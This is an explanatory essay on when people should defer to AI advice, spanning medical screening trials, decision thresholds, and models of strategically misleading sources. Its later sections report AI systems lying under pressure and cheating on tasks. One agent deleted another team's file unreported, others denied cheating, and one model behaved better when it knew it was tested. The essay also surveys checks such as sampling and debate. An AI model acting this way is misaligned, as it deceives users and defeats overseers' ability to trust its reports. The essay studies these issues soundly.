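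Official guidance tends to favour giving people the power to overrule AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such rules rarely specify when to use this power. They also warn that overruling can do harm, citing the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured after a human overrode a computerised safety system. The risk of harm is a good reason not to treat the power to overrule as advice to use it, especially because bail judges and hiring managers chose their exceptions so badly. People should still keep the power, since somebody must be able to stop a system that has plainly broken down.

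The proposal to ask another doctor comes from Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under their "rule of disagreement", a doctor may go ahead if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but must consult another doctor if it contradicts her. They argue that two doctors can explain their reasoning to each other and share responsibility for the result. An AI can't take responsibility, and a doctor who rejects its diagnosis without understanding it can't properly justify doing so.

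Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis from the doctor's and dies before explaining it. They think the doctor must not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The example is less convincing if one separates belief from action. The dead colleague's opinion is still good evidence, and a doctor who orders a biopsy because of it can answer for that decision herself.

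If the second human has the final say, the rule can also lower accuracy, depending on how reliable that person is. Suppose another reader who is also right 70% of the time settles all 34 disputes between the user and the AI, and everyone's errors are independent. Out of 100 leases, about 87 answers will be right, compared with 90 for always following the AI. With a specialist who is right 95% of the time, about 95 will be right.

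Pozzi and colleagues add two practical objections. A clot in the lung may need prompt treatment, so waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. That doctor might also recommend yet another treatment. They also criticise the other half of the rule, which lets a doctor go ahead whenever the AI agrees with her. She and the AI can both be wrong, and their agreement may then stop her from checking.

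Doctors could also exploit the rule. Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a doctor could look at the AI's answer first and fit her own diagnosis to it. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has given her diagnosis.

### Disagreements about facts and about harms

Pozzi and colleagues think the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. The AI may have only a scan, while Parker has also seen the patient. They may have the same evidence but give different weight to the earlier bleeding. Or they may agree about the risks but not about which harm is worse. Both recommendations can be cautious, since the drug protects against the clot and withholding it protects against bleeding.

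People can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about treatment. Suppose the clot has a 4% chance of doing serious harm if left untreated, and the full dose removes this risk but has a 6% chance of causing a major bleed. If the clot's harm counts as 100 units and a bleed as 50, the expected loss is 3 with treatment and 4 without it. But if this patient dreads a bleed as much as the clot's harm, the expected loss with treatment rises to 6, and no treatment is better. An AI could therefore be right about every risk and still recommend the wrong treatment. Asking the patient how much they dread a bleed might prevent this, but more accurate risk estimates wouldn't.

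If the AI lacks evidence, the doctor can supply it or run another test. She might also partly change her plan, for example by prescribing a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues see such compromises as a benefit of disagreement. They can be, but the short course needs its own estimate of risks and benefits. A dose halfway between two recommendations may be too weak to treat the clot and still strong enough to cause bleeding.

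Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every disagreement between clinicians and AI. But a screening programme, in which radiologists read hundreds of thousands of very similar scans, can hardly work without one.

### How breast screening uses AI

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). If either finds it suspicious, a group of radiologists usually discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany's PRAIM study, fewer than one in five recalled women had cancer. Radiologists therefore routinely recall women who they think probably don't have cancer, because missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

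Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans, but radiologists first looked at these scans without the marks. Radiologists were told to defer to the AI only on the riskiest 1% of scans, where they were to recall the woman unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

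After about 80,000 women had taken part, the AI group had needed 44% fewer readings than the group with ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in a final analysis of almost 106,000 women. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

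| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, so Gommers and colleagues could rule out the 20% increase they had set as their limit. The evidence that AI-supported screening detects a larger share of cancers is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. This advantage held for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began. The trial is a less direct guide for the United States because it compared AI-supported reading with double reading, which radiologists there don't routinely do, Dr Berg told Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

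PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was larger but not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist using the AI saw nothing suspicious on a scan it had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

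Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls fell from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. These figures depend on a statistical adjustment, because some radiologists preferred to use the AI for scans it had already tagged as normal. Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. But over half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. Some women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need, and we can't tell how many from the detection rate alone.

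### Scans that the AI flags and people dismiss

In PRAIM, the AI showed 2,233 alerts when it disagreed with radiologists, who changed their minds and accepted 1,077 of them. They recalled 541 women after accepting an alert, and 204 of these women (38%) were diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and found cancer in 20 of them (about 1%). Under the lump example's assumptions, a 1% chance of cancer wouldn't justify a biopsy. But a recall often begins with more imaging, which is less burdensome than a biopsy, and only 82 of these women had a biopsy.

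Eisemann and colleagues didn't know what had happened to the women whose 1,156 alerts were rejected, and planned to investigate after two to three years. With a 2% threshold, accepting all of these alerts would have been better if further tests would have found cancer in more than about 23 of the women.

In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) ran an AI on 10,889 women's scans without showing the results to the usual two readers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers hadn't recalled. Further human review of their scans led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses, seven of them invasive.

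Only 0.8% of the flagged women turned out to have cancer at this stage, compared with 20% of those recalled after the review. The review avoided nearly 1,300 recalls and took 30 seconds or less for 63% of the scans. In just over half of the dismissed cases, the reviewers saw no need for a recall because the breast looked much the same as on the previous mammogram. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have the three-year follow-up, so they don't know how many cancers the reviewers missed.

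Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old British mammograms from about 45,600 women and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, the workflow with AI did about as well as the one with two human readers. It detected 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of the other women, compared with 96.5%. Both detection rates look low because the total includes cancers that doctors found only later, over 39 months of follow-up.

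The pairs overruled the AI for 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had originally diagnosed 13 of these women after the same screening, 28 between screenings (interval cancers) and 52 at the next screening. Either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of all interval cancers before arbitration, but only 9% were still flagged afterwards.

These dismissals weren't all simple mistakes. For 84 of the 93 women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the true location of the cancer, and in 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place. The AI had correctly flagged these women as having cancer, but a reader who looked at the mark would have found no cancer there.

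In the workflow with AI, arbitration cancelled about 3,900 recalls of women without cancer and 117 of women with it. About 3% of the cancelled recalls were therefore for women with cancer, which is slightly above the 2% threshold. But further tests wouldn't have found all of these cancers, especially those where the AI had marked the wrong place. So the pairs may have been right to dismiss so many flags, even though they were wrong in 93 cases.

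An AI's flag also reflects a decision about how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. The system in Aberdeen had four settings, each with a different balance between the two. Suppose an AI and a radiologist both put the chance of cancer at 3%. If the AI flags everything above 2% and the radiologist recalls only women above 4%, they will seem to disagree about the scan, though they disagree only about whether to recall the woman. The right setting can also vary from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a live test of Google's system at 12 sites, which showed that its threshold needed recalibrating. A doctor can avoid some of this confusion by asking for the AI's probability instead of its verdict, provided the probability is well calibrated.

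### Do high stakes change what it is rational to believe?

The doctor who orders a biopsy for the lump is 95% confident that it is benign. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also know this, or reasonably believe it without qualification. According to pragmatic encroachment, different versions of which Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended, the answer depends partly on the stakes.

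The main argument assumes that you may act on what you know. If the doctor knew that the lump was benign, she could decide against a biopsy because it would hurt the patient for nothing. But that would be a bad decision, so she doesn't know that the lump is benign. A student with the same evidence who only has to label the scan for a quiz might know it, because little depends on the answer.

Opponents reply that stakes aren't evidence. If a biopsy did 6 units of harm, the threshold would be 6% and the doctor could leave the lump alone. On the encroachment view, she might then know that the lump is benign, but lose this knowledge when a better needle reduces the harm to 2 units, which seems odd. Opponents can instead reject the assumption about action and say that knowing something doesn't entitle you to ignore a small chance of a terrible error.

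The doctor's decision doesn't depend on who is right, because the expected losses depend on her credence. But she shouldn't let the seriousness of cancer lower that credence, because the size of the loss already accounts for it. Suppose she cuts it from 95% to 80%. Waiting then seems to have an expected loss of 20 units, so she would choose an operation with a loss of 10 units over leaving the lump alone. Over 100 patients, those operations would cause 1,000 units of loss to prevent 500.

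High stakes can still be a good reason to investigate longer before settling on a credence. In special cases they may also be evidence about the answer, for example if they give somebody a motive to mislead.

### Liability

Legal liability can change a doctor's decision without changing how likely the AI is to be right. Kempt and Nagel note that liability for a diagnosis usually stays with the doctor in charge, even if a second opinion influenced it. How courts treat the AI's advice can therefore matter a great deal to her.

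Suppose an AI flags a lump that the doctor thinks has a 1.5% chance of being cancer, which is below the 2% threshold for the patient. If missing a cancer that the AI had flagged would cost the doctor a further 100 units in court, her own threshold falls to 1%, and she has a reason to order a biopsy the patient doesn't need. If courts instead blame doctors who rely on an AI against their own reading, and this adds 8 units to the expected cost of ordering a biopsy on the AI's advice, her threshold rises to 10%, and she has a reason to ignore a flagged lump with a 5% chance of being cancer.

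A patient therefore can't tell from the doctor's recommendation alone whether the doctor believes the AI. The doctor may order a biopsy because she thinks the AI is wrong, because even a small chance of cancer is enough to justify one, or because she fears a lawsuit. The patient can find out more by asking the doctor how likely she thinks cancer is.

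## What if the AI might be misleading on purpose?

A doctor who fears a lawsuit may not recommend what she thinks is best for the patient. Similarly, an AI's answer could differ from its best estimate if its training or its owner's interests favour a different answer. The 79% figure for the lease doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that the AI's errors are accidental.

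In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every intellectual task. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, humanity should defer to such a system's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. But people would know only what the system told them, so they would also need it to be honest, meaning that its statements match its best estimates. Greater ability makes deferring to an honest system more attractive, but it also makes a dishonest one more dangerous, because a system that knows more can better predict which falsehoods people will notice.

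### Accidental and deliberate errors

A source is strategic if its answers depend partly on what they will lead people to do. An honest source can make many mistakes, but it makes them whether or not anyone will check, so its checked answers are a fair sample of the rest. A strategic source's checked answers may not be, because it can answer accurately wherever people check and falsely where it matters.

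Suppose the treasurer of a small charity is right on 80% of yes/no questions about investments, and an AI is right on 99% when it answers honestly. On decisive questions, such as whether to put the charity's reserves into a certain fund, the AI deliberately gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. It then answers about 970 out of 1,000 decisive questions correctly. If the treasurer's errors are independent of the AI's, the treasurer and the AI disagree on about 218 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI is right in about 194 of those disagreements, or 89%.

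| q | AI right on decisive questions | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 2% | 97% | 89% |
| 5% | 94% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% | 67% |
| 20% | 79% | 49% |

The treasurer's own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's once q passes about 19%. But even when q is only 2%, the AI's deliberate falsehoods outnumber its honest mistakes by two to one.

A shrewd AI might mislead the treasurer only on questions the treasurer would get wrong anyway, so that there is no disagreement to investigate. If it still misleads on 20 questions in 1,000, but picks them all from the treasurer's mistakes, it remains right in 96% of their disagreements. But the number of questions on which they agree and are both wrong rises from 2 to about 22. A treasurer who checks the AI only when it disagrees would miss all 20 deliberate falsehoods.

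### When past accuracy isn't evidence of honesty

A good record lowers q only if a misleading system would have been less likely to achieve it. Suppose the treasurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is strategic and misleads on a fifth of decisive questions, and a 90% chance that it is always honest. This makes q 2%. The AI answers 1,000 routine questions, and the treasurer finds that 990 of the answers are correct. A strategic AI would have answered these questions honestly too, to keep the treasurer's trust. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the chance that the AI is strategic stays at 10% and q stays at 2%.

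A long record is strong evidence against an AI that misleads indiscriminately. If the alternative to an honest AI were one that misled on 5% of all questions, checkable or not, the honest AI would be about 730 times as likely to score 198 out of 200, and the treasurer could practically ignore the alternative. But the record is no evidence against an AI that misleads only on questions nobody can check. This is an extreme case of the reference class problem, because the AI has no record on those questions.

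For the same reason, no number of correct answers can prove a suspicious person wrong. A treasurer who puts the chance of deception at 50% without evidence will never have to change that figure because of routine answers. A reasonable estimate must be based on other evidence, such as who benefits from a wrong answer, how the developer trained the system, and how similar systems have behaved.

### What one can learn from an interested source

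Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker who could gain by misleading them. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk", the speaker knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check the claim. Both know how far their interests differ.

Suppose the charity's roof needs repairs that could cost anything from £0 to £10,000, with every figure equally likely. The treasurer wants to spend exactly what is necessary. A roofing firm's AI can calculate the true cost, but the firm wants the charity to spend £1,000 more. If the treasurer believed exact figures, the AI would add £1,000 to each. If the treasurer then subtracted £1,000, the AI would add £2,000, so exact figures would become useless.

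A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the AI reports only whether the cost is below or above £3,000, and the treasurer spends the midpoint of the reported range, either £1,500 or £6,500. If the true cost is £3,000, the firm wants the charity to spend £4,000, which is equally far from both amounts. The firm therefore prefers £1,500 if the cost is lower and £6,500 if it is higher, so the AI has no reason to lie about which side of £3,000 the cost is on.

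The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the listener can learn. An AI whose owner wanted only £500 extra could credibly distinguish three ranges, while one whose owner wanted £2,500 or more extra could tell the treasurer nothing useful. The AI knows the exact cost in every version, so expertise doesn't make up for a conflict of interest. The model assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is too pessimistic if the firm would lose customers if caught. It also assumes that the treasurer knows how large the bias is, which chatbot users usually don't. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how a hidden bias could arise if advertising funded AI assistants, as it funds search engines, and their owners sold control over the assistants' biases to the highest bidder.

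A source can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who must report the result of any investigation truthfully but may choose which investigation to run. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge would convict nobody without evidence, and only the 30 guilty defendants after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

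The judge in this example reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, yet gains nothing from the evidence. Instead of wrongly freeing 30 guilty people, the judge wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones. A judge who thought the investigation was even-handed would be worse off, because they would be far too confident in each conviction.

An AI that chooses which documents to quote is like a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to present. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AI persuasion may often work without explicit lies, by emphasizing some evidence and omitting the rest. The treasurer could confirm every quotation from the fund's prospectus and still reach the wrong conclusion. A better check is to read some pages at random, or to ask what the prospectus would have to contain to change the answer and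 then look for it.

### Predatory experts

Lackey argues against the preemption view by pointing to experts who abuse their authority. One of her cases, as Hexsel describes it in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical standing to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient objects, such a doctor assures her that the procedure is standard. Whether it is standard is a medical question, so preemption seems to require her to believe him and set aside her own reasons for alarm. Lackey concludes that we should reject any view with this result.

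Hexsel defends a limited version of preemption in two ways. The view tells a layperson to adopt what the authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is telling her. If his behaviour was already inappropriate before he spoke, she had good reason to doubt that he believed what he said, so preemption never applied. If he gave the assurance first, she can still reason that he would have said the same thing whether or not he intended to assault her, so his saying it is no evidence that he didn't. This reasoning depends on common knowledge about how predators behave, not on medicine, so his medical authority doesn't override it.

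The reply shows that preemption doesn't oblige anybody to believe a suspected liar. But it gives preemption the same honesty condition as Bostrom's principle, and it helps less when nothing has aroused suspicion. The patient can see what the doctor is doing, but to a treasurer, a false answer about a fund looks like any other answer.

The thought that the AI would say that anyway is also a matter of degree. With q at 20%, the AI gives the right answer 79% of the time, so its answer is 3.8 times as likely to be right as wrong, which is nearly as strong as the treasurer's own reading at 4 to 1. The answer becomes worthless when q is about 50%. If q were higher, the treasurer could do well by believing the opposite of what the AI said, but only until the AI changed its answers in response.

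### Arguments that are too persuasive

People who don't want to take an AI's word can ask for its argument and judge that instead. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper from the University of Cambridge, warns that this may stop working. It draws on computer science to argue that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that training problems make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Finding an argument convincing would then no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion. In the paper's terms, widespread persuasive AI creates an undercutting defeater for beliefs formed through argument.

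Suppose a human adviser can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Hearing a convincing case should then raise the treasurer's confidence in a claim from 50% to 73%. If an AI can make a convincing case for 98% of true claims and 95% of false ones, hearing one should raise that confidence only from 50% to 51%. The treasurer learns almost nothing from the AI's case, despite feeling at least as sure as before.

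The damage could spread to honest arguments, since readers often can't tell who or what wrote a text. The paper also predicts that such systems will worsen motivated reasoning, because anyone who wants to believe something could ask for an excellent argument for it. But the warning applies mainly to arguments that people judge by how convincing they seem, not to ones they can check step by step.

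### Do current systems mislead people?

An AI system that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken rather than deceptive. Researchers can tell the difference by asking a question neutrally, to find out which answer the model settles on, and then asking again in a situation that favours a different answer. A mistaken model gives the same wrong answer both times, while a lying model contradicts its first answer. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) uses this method. Many of the models it tested lied under pressure, and the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest. Those models are now old. The researchers also wrote the pressure into the instructions, so the results show that the models would lie when a situation called for it, but not that they had aims of their own.

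Much of the recent evidence is about cheating on tasks, also called reward hacking, in which an AI agent meets the measure of success without doing the job properly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

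According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across the scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are a good reason to prefer some models to others for unsupervised work.

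They can't stand in for q, though, because an agent that deletes the wrong file hasn't necessarily told anyone anything false, and the scenarios measure behaviour in ordinary tasks, not in rare, high-stakes decisions. Some people do see a connection. Cawley (2026) quotes the view stated in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In support, InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other domains. But a model that is honest about small things could still mislead about large ones, so a low cheating rate is less informative than a high one.

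Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found behavior closer to deception. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Nobody had told the models to cheat. An automated monitor looked for violations and may have missed some, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. A false denial isn't always a lie, since models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately, but these denials show that asking an AI whether it cheated is a poor test.

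Early evidence also suggests that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when an added sentence said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also gave materially false descriptions of some of its solutions. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome. But if a model does behave better when tested, its test results will overstate how honest it is in use.

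The most direct assessments of whether an AI system might mislead on purpose concern Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. It distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which a good track record would not reveal. The report argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

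Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

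This evidence makes it hard for the treasurer to defend a q of exactly zero, but it doesn't establish what q should be. No study has shown that a leading chatbot gives ordinary users false answers to a fifth of their important questions. Choosing between 0.1% and 2% is harder, and at 2% the AI's chance of being right in a dispute is already 7 percentage points lower than with no deception.

### Checks that work on a dishonest source

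One remedy is to ask for outputs people can verify without trusting the AI, such as machine-checked proofs. This works best when the check covers the whole question. If the AI picks the cheapest of 40 quotes for the roof, the treasurer can confirm the choice by sorting the quotes by price. If it lists six of a fund's charges, the treasurer can confirm all six and still not know whether the AI left one out.

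When answers are expensive to verify, the treasurer can check a sample, provided that the AI can't tell which answers will be in it. The treasurer could pick ten decisive questions at random after the AI has answered and pay an independent accountant to investigate them. An honest AI would get all ten right 90% of the time, while one that misleads on a fifth of such questions would get all ten right only about 10% of the time. A perfect score on these ten questions, unlike 1,000 routine answers, would lower the chance that the AI is strategic from 10% to about 1.2% and raise the chance that it is right in a dispute from 89% to 95%.

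Test questions with known answers are cheaper but provide weaker evidence, because the AI may recognise them. If it recognised half of them and answered those honestly, a perfect score would lower the chance of deception only to 3.7%. Sampling is also poor at detecting rare deception. If an AI misleads on 2% of decisive questions, it would take about 110 correct answers in a row to provide the same evidence. An accountant also can't look up the answers to some decisive questions, such as whether a fund will survive the next thirty years.

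### Debate and opposed interests

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs could debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. If one AI claims that the charity can withdraw its money at any time, the other can point to the sentence on page 61 of the prospectus that allows the fund to suspend withdrawals, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole document.

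An experiment by Khan and colleagues in 2024 gave some support to this idea. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who hadn't read the story chose between them. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But one debater always defended the correct answer, and the judges could rely on quotations from the text. In a dispute about an investment, both AIs may be defending wrong answers, and the important facts may not be in any document. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also says it is unclear how well debate would work, and adds that the AIs may not be able to catch each other's lies.

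Having AIs check one another could spread misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These agents were cooperating, so the results may not carry over to debaters with opposite goals, but they suggest that a reviewing AI should see as little as possible of how other AIs did the task.

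Opposed interests can help even without a formal debate. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a decision-maker can sometimes learn the truth from competing parties who are all biased, if each can withhold facts but not forge them. A fact that hurts one side usually helps another, which will reveal it. The treasurer could therefore put the same question to the fund's AI and a rival fund's AI, and compare what each leaves out. This fails if both funds benefit from hiding the same fact, such as that an ordinary savings account would be better. It also fails if the two AIs are copies of one model or tend to make the same mistakes.

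A source's interests also affect how much weight each of its answers deserves. Suppose the fund's AI recommends the fund in 99% of the cases where it suits the charity and 60% of those where it doesn't. If the treasurer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund is suitable, a recommendation raises that only to 62%. But if the AI advises against its own company's fund, the chance that the fund is unsuitable rises to 98%. Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves far more trust, as long as the treasurer has correctly identified that interest.

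### Steps that one can undo

The treasurer can also limit deference to actions that the charity can reverse. Suppose the AI recommends an investment and the treasurer disagrees. Following the AI gains 10 units if it is right. If it is wrong, a reversible investment loses 5 units, while one that locks up the money loses 200. The table shows the expected gain from following the AI, compared with doing nothing.

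| q | Reversible investment | Irreversible investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9.4 | +1.8 |
| 2% | +8.4 | −13 |
| 20% | +2.3 | −98 |

If the AI is certainly honest, the irreversible investment is barely worthwhile, and a 2% chance of deliberate deception is enough to make it not worthwhile. The reversible investment is still worthwhile at a 20% chance of deception, even though the AI is then slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

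A strategic AI could defeat this remedy by being honest about every reversible step and misleading only about the one that can't be undone. Fifty successful small investments would add to its good record without making the large one safer. Small steps can also add up to an irreversible one. If the treasurer moves the reserves a little at a time into accounts that only the AI manages, each transfer looks easy to reverse, but after the last one the charity may be unable to get its money back without the AI's cooperation.

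Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. A patient whose doctor rejects a correct diagnosis may die of the disease, and a charity that keeps all its money in cash may slowly lose purchasing power to inflation.

### What it costs to refuse an honest AI

The main argument for listening to the AI anyway is that refusing would lead to more mistakes. Over 1,000 decisive questions, the treasurer alone would make 200 mistakes. An honest AI would make 10, and an AI that deliberately misled on 2% of questions would give about 30 wrong answers. Refusing to listen would therefore add about 170 mistakes to avoid 20 deliberate falsehoods. In medicine, many of the additional mistakes would harm patients.

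People who refuse an AI's advice have to get advice somewhere else. A financial adviser may earn a commission, and a friend may want company in a bad investment. Nobody demands proof that human advisers have a q of zero, so demanding it only of the AI would be inconsistent. Refusal can also perpetuate itself, because a treasurer who never consults the AI on anything important will never collect the sampled answers that might justify trusting it.

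But counting mistakes assumes they all do equal harm, and a strategic source would choose its falsehoods for their effect. If each deliberate falsehood does more than about 9.5 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the treasurer's 200 mistakes do less harm in total, even at a q of 2%. One AI may also advise millions of people and could mislead many of them about the same thing at once, whereas human advisers mislead their clients separately. Both points matter most for a few very important decisions. On ordinary questions, where a falsehood would benefit nobody much and do limited damage, the case against refusing is much stronger.
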